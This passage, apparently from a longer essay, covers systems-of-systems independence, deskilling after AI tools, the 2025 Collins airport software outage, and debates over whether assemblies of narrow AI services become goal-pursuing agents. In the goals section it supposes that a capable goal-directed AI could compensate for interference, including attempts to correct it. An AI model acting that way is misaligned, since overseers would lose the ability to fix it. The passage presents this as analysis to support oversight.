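During the outage, Cloudflare customers who could still reach their settings could manage without bot scores for a while. Systems engineers call this ability to carry on without a component *operational independence*, and it is half of Maier's definition of a system of systems. It bears on premise 4, that people review what matters, because people who can carry on without a component are freer to reject its output.

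### Maier's two criteria

Engineers usually define a system as a collection of components organized to perform some function. Maier points out that this definition makes a personal computer a system of systems, because its disk drive and monitor are systems too. A term that covers nearly everything doesn't help designers, so he reserves "system of systems" for assemblies that meet two criteria.

Operational independence means that if someone takes the whole apart, the component systems "must be able to usefully operate independently", serving their own customers or operators. Managerial independence means that they do operate independently in practice, with owners who acquire them separately and keep running them at least partly for their own purposes after they join the whole. An assembly must meet both criteria to qualify as a system of systems, however complex it is.

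Later reference works often list more features. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in an online handbook for systems engineers, lists five characteristics from Maier's work, including geographical distribution, but distinguishes them from criteria. Maier argues that distance is a poor test. Independently developed weapons and sensors on one warship could form a system of systems, but a network covering hundreds of square miles might not be one if a single strong authority controls it.

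His main military example is an air-defense network, which links radars, missile batteries, fighter aircraft, guns and command centers. While the links work, commanders can choose the best weapon for each target based on the whole battle, and can use radars selectively so that the enemy has trouble targeting them. If the links fail, the units fall back to looser arrangements, the last of which is a single gunner with binoculars. The gunner will presumably hit far fewer aircraft than the network, but can still see a target and decide whether to fire.

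Maier adds that the network is no longer a system of systems if a single organization buys and runs it and "carefully expunges any redundancy" that lets the elements run on their own. The radars and missiles might look the same. A series of budget decisions can therefore change what kind of system it is without anyone intending the change or noticing when it happens.

### Types of central authority

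Maier distinguishes three types of system of systems by how much control the center has. Later work adds a fourth, "acknowledged", which IEEE's *Systems Of Systems* places between directed and collaborative. The table's example of an acknowledged system is hypothetical, and the other examples are Maier's.

| Type | Central authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for set purposes, though the parts could run alone | Most air-defense networks |
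| Acknowledged | The whole has recognized objectives, but the center has limited authority | A regional health service sets targets for hospitals that buy their own triage software |
| Collaborative | The center cannot compel anyone, and the parts cooperate more or less voluntarily | The Internet |
| Virtual | There is no central authority and no agreed purpose | National economies |

The type of system of systems determines who can fix a problem. According to SEBoK's *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, the owner of a directed system may have the authority and the money to require changes to its parts. In acknowledged and collaborative systems, each part's owner decides whether to change it.

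Maier traces many troubled projects to builders who treat a collaborative system as a directed one. They have less control than they believe, and they count on cooperation that doesn't reliably happen. A central manager can, within limits, order a part of the system to act against its own interest, but a voluntary partner is unlikely to agree to that. A hospital would make this mistake if it assumed that a supplier would keep an old triage model running because the hospital's staffing rules depended on it. The supplier may have hundreds of other customers and good reasons to retire the model.

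Builders can also mistake a virtual system for a collaborative one, and then new uses surprise them. Maier's example is the World Wide Web, which its designers planned for exchanging scientific data. The marketing team that quietly starts using a fraud score is a smaller example.

The International Space Station, still in development when Maier wrote, fell between his categories. Different national space agencies were building the components, and NASA had limited influence over whether Russia would deliver its part on schedule, or at all. Yet most components were of little use alone, and the station could not stay in orbit without one Russian component. The components therefore had considerable managerial independence but hardly any operational independence. Maier's advice for such cases seems sound. He says that a design without redundancy is cheaper and makes sense for managers who really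 control all the parts, but that managers without that control should pay for redundancy.

A company that rents five AI tools from five suppliers can easily end up in the space station's position. It controls none of the tools, and losing any one of them may leave it unable to work.

### What carries over to the parts of one product

Research on systems of systems doesn't automatically apply to narrow AI components, because many of them are subfunctions inside one product. For example, a program that finds lane markings has no customers of its own, and the carmaker runs it only to drive the car. By both of Maier's criteria, the car is a single system, not a system of systems.

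| Finding | Does it apply to the parts of one product? |
|---|---|
| Parts that each work as specified can cause harm together | Yes. The chemical reactor in England was a single plant |
| Wrong assumptions at interfaces cause failures | Yes. Uber's path predictor and classifier were parts of one car's software |
| Nobody has the access or authority to test the whole | No. The developer has both, though it may not use them |
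| Owners change their parts for their own reasons | Only if the developer rents a part from someone else |
| The parts remain useful when the whole breaks up | Usually not |

The findings on interactions and interfaces carry over most easily because much of the evidence for them came from systems with one owner and so didn't depend on Maier's definition. The findings about divided authority mostly don't carry over, which favors Drexler's picture of a product designed by a single developer. But the resilience that Maier's systems have by definition doesn't carry over either, so a developer who wants it has to design it in.

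Even in a real system of systems, independence doesn't guarantee safety. Maier notes that the Internet, where control is distributed, and the more centralized telephone system have both proved vulnerable to failures that spread across the network.

His criteria also concern equipment and the organizations that run it, whereas review depends on people. A summarizer might work well on its own even though the doctors who use it no longer have time to read full records. *Operational independence* here therefore includes the people who use a component. They have it if they can still do useful work after someone disconnects the component. The test also applies to people who use a single product.

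### How independence disappears

Maier argues that a system of systems, whose parts can operate independently, always costs more than a single integrated system built for the same joint purpose, because its parts can also do other things and duplicate one another's abilities. The duplication survives if people value what the parts do separately, or if no single customer pays the full cost and so nobody tries to minimize it. Once one organization pays the full cost, it has a reason to cut the duplication.

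Suppose an insurer has 40 assessors who each settle 15 claims a day, or 600 together. It then installs a chain in which one program reads the documents, a second estimates the damage and a third flags possible fraud. Eight assessors can now approve 75 claims each a day, and the other 32 leave. At $60,000 per assessor, this saves $1.92 million a year. If the chain fails for ten working days once a decade, at a cost to the insurer of $5 million each time, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. On these figures the cut makes sense for the insurer, but the calculation leaves out the losses to policyholders whose claims are delayed.

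Manual procedures tend to lapse next, even if nobody abolishes them. The paper form goes out of date when the payment system starts to require a new field, and the colleague who knew how to handle flood damage retires. The procedure may still be in the manual years later, and a manager who checks only the manual will think the insurer still has a fallback.

Skills can fade even in people who stay. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on clinical expertise, describes the usual explanation, that delegating a task removes opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation. New employees who have only ever approved the model's estimates never learned to make their own.

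Finally, components can become *tightly coupled*, meaning that one step triggers the next before anyone can step in. Suppose a bank's model approves loans in the afternoon and the bank pays them out the next morning. A fraud officer has about 15 hours to stop a suspicious loan. If the bank switches to instant payment, she has a few seconds. The model and her authority are the same, but she no longer has time to use that authority.

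Organizations often have good reasons to tighten coupling. Customers like instant loans, and people are too slow for some tasks. Sommerer, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *Systems-of-Systems Engineering in Air and Missile Defense*, describe a prototype radar for a naval system called Typhon that could track several targets while sending guidance updates to several missiles in flight. A crew relaying those updates by voice could hardly have kept up. This design effectively joined the radar, the missiles and the control computer into a single system. The Navy never fielded Typhon, but many of its concepts went into the far more capable Aegis system.

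These changes also reinforce one another. With eight assessors instead of 40, the insurer's manual route is so slow that managers have little reason to keep it open, and the assessors then get even less practice.

### A severability test

One of Maier's design principles is that it should be possible to remove components without destroying the system's purpose. This suggests disconnecting each component in turn, ideally in a real drill, to test whether the remaining people could still make decisions, how well, and for how long.

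The insurer's three components would give different answers.

| Disconnected component | Could the assessors still decide? | How well? |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Yes, by reading the documents themselves | About as accurately, but more slowly |
| Damage estimator | Only those who know how to estimate damage | It depends on how recently they practiced |
| Fraud model | Yes, one claim at a time | They would miss patterns across thousands of claims |

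How long they could continue depends partly on how fast the backlog grows. If the whole chain fails and the eight assessors each settle 15 claims a day, they settle 120 of the 600 daily claims, and the backlog grows by 480 a day. If lack of practice has slowed them to ten each, they settle only 80. Even at the faster rate, a ten-day failure leaves 4,800 unsettled claims. If the assessors can then work 10% faster than usual with the repaired chain, they clear 60 extra claims a day and need 80 working days to catch up.

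The test is relevant to review because it gives some evidence of the assessor's competence. An assessor who can't estimate damage without the model is unlikely to notice when its estimate is wrong, so her approval adds little even when everything works. But the test doesn't establish who makes the decision. A surgeon may need an X-ray to decide whether to operate, but she still interprets it and makes the decision herself. Passing the test doesn't prove that review happens either, since capable assessors may approve claims without looking at them.

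Disconnecting one component at a time can also miss shared weaknesses. Two tools meant to back each other up may run on the same cloud service, and the controls for switching off a faulty tool may depend on that service too, as many Cloudflare customers discovered. Testing components in pairs would reveal more of these problems. Ten components make 45 pairs, which is too many for live drills but probably manageable on paper.

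### The Collins failure of September 2025

An involuntary test of this kind took place at several European airports. Collins Aerospace, a subsidiary of the American company RTX, supplies software called MUSE that lets airlines share check-in desks and gates. Sharing saves each airline from maintaining its own equipment, which is the kind of economy Maier describes. RTX's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, reports that the company learned on September 19, 2025, that systems supporting MUSE contained ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's computers or files and demands payment.

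People could still decide who should board. Staff wrote boarding passes by hand and brought in laptops, and the European Commission said that air traffic control and aviation safety were unaffected (Newsday, 2025). Checking a passport against a booking is a simple task with clear rules, so this was a relatively easy case for people to take over.

How well they managed varied. According to airport figures in The Standard, airlines at Brussels canceled 25 of 234 scheduled departures on Saturday and 50 of 257 on Sunday, or about 15% over the weekend. The airport credited extra staff, as well as online check-in and self-service bag drop, which still worked. It asked airlines to cancel half of Monday's departures, but The Brussels Times' *Cyberattack at Brussels Airport* reported only 40 cancellations out of 277.

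At Heathrow, 47% of departing flights were late on Saturday, according to City AM's *Heathrow passengers hit by second day of disruption after cyber attack*. British Airways was largely unaffected because it had its own backup systems. In Berlin, self-service kiosks still worked for passengers of 19 airlines, which Berlin Brandenburg Airport's *Operations at BER remain stable* (2025) attributes to "deliberately redundant" infrastructure. Some airlines there switched to their own systems, while others checked passengers in by hand. The airport reported that most delays were under an hour, although Logan, in *Two-thirds of flights still delayed at Berlin Airport after cyberattack*, expected most of Monday's flights to be delayed.

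The disruption lasted much longer than a weekend. Berlin Brandenburg Airport's *Update on cyber attack on BER service provider* (2025), from October 2, reports that almost all flights could operate, but waits were longer and staff were still returning baggage left behind. Collins hoped to restore the system by October 5, after which the airport would run security tests and gradually reconnect airlines. In the first days, the airport had called on its fire brigade and volunteers to help carry suitcases, which they presumably couldn't have done indefinitely.

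Collins could not guarantee that it could restore the affected systems at Brussels Airport, so the airport instead installed a replacement with 500 workstations that it had planned for November, according to The Brussels Times' *No more cancellations expected at Brussels Airport on Monday*. MUSE ran on the customers' own networks, but customers still had to wait for Collins to supply a secure version unless they had or bought another system.

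In these reports, the organizations that had kept duplicate systems coped best, but the airports and airlines relied on MUSE to different degrees, so this is not a controlled comparison. The failure was also easy to recognize because the software stopped, so everyone knew they needed the fallback. If a component keeps returning plausible but wrong results, nobody knows to switch to pen and paper.

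### Do skills fade?

The airports needed their staff to remember fairly simple tasks. Reviewing a learned model's output often takes more skill, and a study of Polish endoscopists suggests that such skill could decline quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centers that introduced a tool in late 2021 to highlight polyps, small growths in the bowel, on the screen during an examination. The tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the study could compare examinations without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those on tool-free days in the three months after.

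The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain it.

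This result calls for caution because the study was observational and the centers' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the tool. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Rates fell most at the two centers where they had initially been highest, as one would expect if those initial rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

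Even if the tool did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months seems short for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the tool become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the effect might be easier to reverse than a true loss of skill, but it would be just as bad for a patient examined without the tool.

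Two other studies did not find a decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of a detection tool. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. For experienced endoscopists, this share was 28.3% before and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's change from before to after was statistically significant.

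This doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of roughly 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists did very few examinations in the last phase. The designs also differ, since the Polish endoscopists were still using the tool on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect could disappear after people stop using the tool.

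A Japanese study fits that explanation less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) examined a hospital that installed a detection tool in half of its examination rooms, so examinations with and without the tool continued side by side from 2021 to 2023. The study found no decline in detection without the tool across 4,712 matched examinations. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide some decline.

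The evidence that a detection tool erodes skill is therefore weak so far, since one study found a decline and two found none. All three studies concern one perceptual task that endoscopists continued to perform by hand with the tool's help. The results may have little bearing on the insurer's assessors, who stopped estimating damage altogether and whose skills would presumably suffer more.

### If the tool is better than the person

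Someone could accept all of this and still see no problem, since people already depend on calculators and X-ray machines, and few patients would want a doctor to give up a better method just to stay in practice. The case for relying on some AI tools is strong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people. The workload fell by 44%, and the number of cancers that surfaced between screenings did not rise. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a detection device raised adenoma detection regardless of the endoscopist's skill in a US study of over 334,000 colonoscopies.

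Simple arithmetic supports this view too. Let *u* be the detection rate of people who never had the tool, *a* their rate with it, and *v* their rate without it once they have come to depend on it. If the tool is unavailable for a fraction *f* of cases, dependence gives the better average when

(1 − *f*)*a* + *fv* > *u*

Suppose *u* is 28%, *a* is 34% and *v* is 22%. Dependence is then better as long as the tool is available more than half the time. If it is available 99% of the time, the average is 33.9%, so even a serious loss of skill barely lowers the average.

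The result depends on whether *a* is really higher than *u*. In the Polish study, the detection rate with the tool was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same group achieved before the tool arrived. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the workload problem affects this comparison too. But Budzyń and colleagues use it to point out that if exposure to a tool makes people worse without it, trials that compare the two conditions during the same period will overstate the benefit, because the relevant comparison is with people who haven't yet become dependent.

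A higher detection rate also does not necessarily mean better results for patients. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the additional growths detected in colonoscopy are very small adenomas, doctors using the tools remove more harmless growths, and no randomized trial has yet shown that the tools reduce cancers or deaths.

Moreover, *a* can change, because a tool that outperformed people at one hospital may do worse at another, or with next year's patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a sepsis model already in clinical use that scored 0.63 in an independent evaluation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* argues that people need unaided skill to recognize when a tool is wrong, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, the group it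 addresses. An organization could partly replace individual skill with audits of patient outcomes, but in cancer screening those outcomes may take years to appear.

An easier precaution is to do some cases without the tool, as the Polish centers did for research. This gives people practice and produces a current estimate of *v*, though the estimate is useful mainly for groups. If an endoscopist does 50 unaided examinations a year, the margin of error on their detection rate is about 12 percentage points. For 20 such endoscopists combined, it is about 3. If the tool really is better, this precaution raises an ethical problem, because the patients examined without it get worse care.

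Dependence can therefore be a reasonable choice, but it changes which safety claim an organization can make. If its employees can't judge a case without the tool, the organization can cite the tool's measured performance, but it can't rely on their approval as an independent check. Some developers openly base their safety claim on measured performance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking each result. In a trial with 900 people, it correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets set in advance. The insurer could test its chain in the same way and settle small claims automatically, instead of paying eight people to approve estimates they can't evaluate.

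## Can an assembly of narrow tools pursue goals?

An insurer's chain of tools that settles small claims automatically has some autonomy, but it doesn't obviously have a goal. The difference matters because much of the concern about advanced AI is about systems that pursue goals. Drexler argues that a collection of services can do almost anything useful without becoming such a system, while his critics expect useful collections to turn into agents anyway. The disagreement is partly substantive and partly due to people using "autonomous" for three properties that can occur separately.

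### Action, ability and goals

A system *acts without review* when it determines outcomes that nobody with a real chance to change them has examined. It has *general ability* when it can do many kinds of tasks, including ones nobody planned for. It *pursues a goal* when it adjusts its behavior as circumstances change so that it keeps producing the same result. A practical test for a goal is to put an obstacle between the system and that result and see whether the system works around it.

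Suppose a bank's rule freezes every account with a fraud score above 0.9, and fraudsters learn to split their transfers so that their accounts score 0.85. The rule then freezes fewer accounts, but it doesn't lower its threshold or check for other signs of fraud. It has no goal and hardly any ability, yet it still locks out a customer who scores 0.91 before anyone reviews the case.

Thermostats do pursue goals, in a thin sense. In an open-plan office, one thermostat might turn on the heating below 22 degrees while another turns on the cooling above 20. Each responds to the weather, open windows and crowded meetings, and can do nothing else. But the two together have no target. At 21 degrees, the heating and cooling both run, working against each other until someone notices the energy use.

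A company can pursue profit for decades, even if its entire staff changes. If a supplier fails, the company finds another, and if the chief executive leaves, the board appoints a successor. The company can also hire people with most of the skills it lacks. Yet people review many of its important decisions.

| System | Acts without review? | General ability? | Pursues a goal as circumstances change? |
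|---|---|---|---|
| Account-freezing rule | Yes | No | No |
| Network of thermostats | Yes | No | Each device does, but the network may not |
| General model that answers a researcher's questions | No, if she checks the answers before using them | Yes | Not beyond answering |
| Company | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |

Unreviewed autonomous behavior therefore requires neither general ability nor a goal. Even if Drexler is entirely right about agents, the bank's rule would still lock people out without anyone noticing. Goals matter mainly because they make a system harder to correct. If someone opens a window to cool an office, the thermostat turns on the heating. It compensates for whatever lowers the temperature, without any intent to resist the person. A more capable system with a goal could compensate for many more kinds of interference, possibly including attempts to fix it.

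### The dispute over Drexler's services

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, set out the main objections to it early, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He expects services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that can do everything, but he doubts that this arrangement would last. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

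One of Ngo's reasons is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He can't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. He accepts that an advanced system might have modules inside it, but he objects to requiring modules whose roles people can specify or understand, since he expects systems that learn their own internal structure to perform better. He also points out that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, merging them would probably be more efficient.

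Ngo's other main argument is that people could be removed from the process. If a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI service proposes or on how another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep her. Its narrow systems could gradually merge into a single system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an instruction as open-ended as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Even without a merger, some service has to choose and combine the others for each new job. It would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow plans over long periods, so it is the service least likely to stay bounded.

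Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in July 2022 in an invented dialogue with an "Imaginary Eric", though he warned that he might be misrepresenting the real Eric. He expects that if developers split AI into separate services, they will either lose whatever makes intelligence powerful or make one service so generally intelligent that the whole problem of controlling it returns. He adds that other developers won't accept the split, and that their systems could cause a catastrophe before people using confined services could prevent it.

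In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, an online collection of his posts, Drexler replies that he never assumed intelligence had to be limited. He treats intelligence as a property, like the capacity to predict or solve problems, rather than an entity with desires. A service could therefore be superhuman at engineering design, strategic planning or adversarial testing while its task stays bounded in time and resources. He suggests using such services to prepare for the more dangerous systems that others might build. He has also proposed "open agencies" as an alternative to a single opaque agent. In an open agency, people provide guidance and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems.

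This reply seems to answer half of Soares's dilemma. Drexler can accept that one service contains enormous ability, because he denies that ability brings a goal with it. Ngo's starting point is that humans, the only general intelligence we know, pursue open-ended goals. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) responds that biological evolution shaped our intuitions about intelligence and that AI comes about differently. But his reply doesn't remove the commercial pressure Ngo describes, because a company can deliberately give a system an open-ended goal, whatever the system would have done by default. So far, neither side has offered an experiment that would settle the dispute.

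### Foundation models and trained specialists

Drexler wrote his report just before large general-purpose models, often called *foundation models*, became dominant. These models made it less plausible that developers would train a separate specialist for each job. Suppose a specialist costs $100 million to train from scratch, while a general model costs $1 billion, plus $1 million to adapt it to each job. For 50 jobs, the specialists cost $5 billion and the general model costs $1.05 billion. With these invented figures, the general model is cheaper for 11 or more jobs.

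In the online discussion *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, one participant argues that AI could have developed into Drexler's modular world but instead produced three big laboratories with three big models. Another agrees that ChatGPT's instances all being copies of one another counts against Drexler, but disputes that the field is moving toward one huge system that acts as a unit. Both points seem right. Many copies of a model can work on unrelated jobs for different customers without sharing a plan.

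Drexler acknowledges that he once pictured specialized systems providing specialized services. He now argues that general ability makes specialization easier, because developers can give one model many focused roles through further training or prompts. This is compatible with bounded roles, but it weakens the diversity he relies on to prevent collusion. He accepts that copies of a model "collude" in the trivial sense that they give identical answers, possibly deceptive ones, to identical inputs.

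### Hanson's question about lumpy tasks

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks the dispute is about how finely tasks can be divided. As he reads them, Drexler and his critics agree that what passes between services is easier to see and control than what happens inside them. They disagree about whether efficiency will create large "lumps", services so broad that splitting them would be very wasteful but leaving them whole would be frightening.

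Hanson compares this with the size of firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant monopolies, but most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would become that large. A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a useful contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise, buying it is usually more efficient. Hanson thinks AI safety writers too readily assume that this history, and the history of large software projects, won't apply to AI.

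The analogy is useful, though it supports Drexler less than Hanson suggests. Even a medium-sized firm combines many specialists into something that pursues profit as circumstances change, so small lumps by economic standards could still be agents. Coordinating AI systems may also be much easier or much harder than coordinating people. Researchers can at least measure how well a task divides.

### Do teams of models outperform single models?

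Many researchers have compared teams of language models with single models, but the teams usually do more computing. Five agents that debate for two rounds make about ten model calls, so comparing them with a single call can't separate the benefit of communication from the benefit of extra computing. A simple alternative is to ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer.

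Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies for this problem. In one of them, across 14 combinations of model and test, a single attempt averaged 67.0% correct, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, and a majority vote over the five agents' first answers, before the debate, averaged 74.7%. Debate therefore lost accuracy that voting had already gained, which a comparison with only a single attempt would hide. Across the audit, multi-agent systems averaged 4.2 percentage points below single-agent baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget. The multi-agent system beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it had no advantage over repeated sampling.

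In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and multi-agent teams the same limit on reasoning text for questions that require several linked facts. Single agents matched or beat the teams across three families of models. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long input, or when the team can use more computing. But in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team and a single agent both scored 73.9%, even though the team used two to three times as much computing.

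There is less evidence on the other side. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that with similar amounts of computation, debate beat repeated sampling by 1.3 percentage points, and a *mixture of agents*, in which models build on one another's answers, beat it by 2.7. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment on the same test, debate lost by 1.5 points. Differences this small could easily depend on the model and the set-up.

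Teams may do better when the work divides into pieces. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that generates code and verifies that it is correct, splitting the job into subgoals for agents that share their progress. With GPT-5, giving more computing to a single attempt by this team helped until about 1,200 model calls, while an agent that worked in sequence did better to start a fresh attempt after about 22. This result comes from a single system, but together with the ties and losses in the other studies, it fits Hanson's view that the answer depends on the task.

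Most of these measurements test agents that receive the same question and the same evidence. *PACE* proves that communication between such agents cannot add information about the answer, although it can still help a model that reasons imperfectly. Components in a real chain often have different data, so together they can have information that none of them has alone. Suppose three tools each see one coin flip, and the answer is whether the number of heads is odd. One tool can only guess, and so can two tools that share what they saw, because the answer depends on all three flips. If all three share what they saw, they can get the answer right every time.

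Information held somewhere in the system helps only if the components pass it on and use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence among agents and found that their debate did worse than choosing among the four options at random, and worse than a placebo version in which the messages had the wrong content. The experiment used one open-weight model, so it doesn't show that stronger models would fail too.

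The results give some support to Ngo's prediction that efficiency will favor merging services, at least for tasks that don't divide well. They are less reassuring about safety than they might look. Matching budgets is the right way to test whether communication helps, but an owner who wants a hard task done may spend ten times as much. A team that ties with a single agent is also as capable as that agent, and test scores don't measure whether a system has a goal.

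### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety researchers assume it will be one model from one developer, who can test it before release. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that AGI might instead first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but each fall short of general intelligence. The paper cites Drexler's services as a precedent but draws a more worrying conclusion from a similar picture.

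One example is a financial report produced by four agents. Agent A delegates the search for market news and company filings to agent B. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyze the trends, and agent A combines everything into a summary. None of the agents could have produced this analysis alone.

This example illustrates division of labor well, but it isn't strong evidence of a new kind of ability, because the agents differ mainly in their tools. If agent A also had a search engine, a document reader and permission to run code, it could perhaps write the report by itself. The example is more useful as a point about permissions, since an engineer who confirms that no single agent can both read company filings and run code has learned little about what the group can do.

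Tomašev and colleagues think shared protocols could make such groups common. The Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to data sources, and Agent2Agent lets agents communicate. With standards like these, an agent can find and use another agent's skill without anyone building a custom connection. The effort needed to connect agents would then limit how dense the network becomes. If connecting them takes almost no effort, the network could grow faster than the safeguards around it.

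The other important component is the *orchestrator*, which divides a task and assigns the pieces. It is much the same as Ngo's overseer. A better orchestrator could suddenly make the whole network more capable, even if every other agent stayed the same. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a network without a central orchestrator, in which agents borrow or buy skills directly from one another.

People could also be part of the patchwork. If the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs, the paper still counts the whole as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. This bears on premise 4, that people review what matters. An inspector who photographs a damaged roof for an automated claims system takes part in the process but has no say over the claim.

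Nobody would necessarily notice when a patchwork crossed the threshold, so the paper proposes several signs to watch for:

- The network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects.
- The hardest task that the best group of agents can complete keeps getting harder.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability at a rising rate.
- Stable groups with heavy communication form inside the network and persist as "intelligence cores".

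The first of these is hard to apply. Ten agents can form 1,023 different groups, counting single agents, and twenty can form more than a million, so nobody could test them all. The audit of multi-agent studies suggests another problem. A group may solve a task that each member fails on its first attempt, even though one member would have succeeded with as much computing as the whole group used. A fair test has to give the single agent the same amount of computing as the group.

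The hypothesis is an argument about a possible future, and the paper reports no experiment. It is also mostly about ability, and a network could show every one of these signs while doing only what its users ask, just as an economy can produce almost anything without aiming at any of it.

### Better coordination with unchanged agents

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, September 2026) presents a mathematical model of one way a population could change suddenly while its members stay the same. In the model, agents meet in pairs and each chooses to go or defer, like drivers at a narrow bridge. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents that choose independently at the game's mixed equilibrium average only 2.5, so they gain by taking complementary roles.

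Each agent has a public record of its past choices, which slowly fades. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy reading of how their records differ. The one with more of a record of going tends to go again, and the other defers. Those choices then enter their records and make the difference larger. Whether roles last depends on whether this feedback outweighs the fading. In simplified form, the strength of the feedback is

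*L* = *A*(1 − *r*)

where *A* combines how long records last, how well agents read them, how clear the signal is and how established the convention is. The correlation *r* describes the matching rule, the way the platform chooses partners. It is 0 for random pairs, approaches −1 when the platform pairs agents from opposite ends of the ranking, and approaches 1 when it pairs similar agents. Small differences die out when *L* is below 1 and grow into lasting roles when it is above 1.

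Suppose *A* is 0.6. If the platform pairs agents at random, *L* is 0.6 and no roles form. If it starts to pair opposites, *L* rises to 1.2 and the population splits into agents that usually go and agents that usually defer. The platform changed only how it pairs agents, so an evaluator who tested each agent's ability to read signals before and after the new rule would get the same results.

The agents' own abilities still matter, because even with the best matching, *A* has to exceed 0.5. A population that reads signals badly enough never forms roles. The spread of the population's records provides some warning. Below the threshold, it is 1/(1 − *L*) times what random noise alone would produce, which is 2.5 times at *L* = 0.6 and 10 times at *L* = 0.9. Measuring it requires access to the whole population's records, which the platform's operator may have but the owner of one agent doesn't.

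These results come from equations and simulations of simple agents, including one simulation with 2,500 agents, not from measurements of deployed AI. The paper's connection between the model and patchwork AGI is also an argument, not a measurement. The model produces a division of roles that raises average income, which is far short of general intelligence. The population also doesn't pursue the higher income as a goal. If the platform went back to random matching, the roles would fade, and nothing in the population would act to restore them.

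### Group agency

People have long asked whether companies, courts and states can have goals of their own. Tomašev and colleagues refer to the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* (2011) gives the best-known modern answer. List and Pettit hold that an agent needs three things: states that represent how the world is, states that specify how it should be, and the ability to act on the world when the two don't match. Their simplest example is a small robot that watches cylinders on a table and sets upright any that fall over. The conditions don't require consciousness, and groups as well as individuals can meet them.

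A group also has to keep its judgments reasonably consistent, which is harder than it seems. Suppose three models vote on an insurance claim. The policy requires payment if and only if the damage is covered and the customer filed on time.

| | Is the damage covered? | Was the claim on time? | Should the insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | No | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | No |
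| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model's votes are consistent, but the majority votes that both conditions for payment are met and also votes against paying. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure satisfying a few modest requirements, such as treating all voters alike, can always avoid this kind of inconsistency. If the insurer counted votes only on the two conditions and derived the payment decision from them, it would pay a claim that two of its three models voted against. This is why List and Pettit think a group can hold a judgment that isn't simply the sum of its members' judgments.

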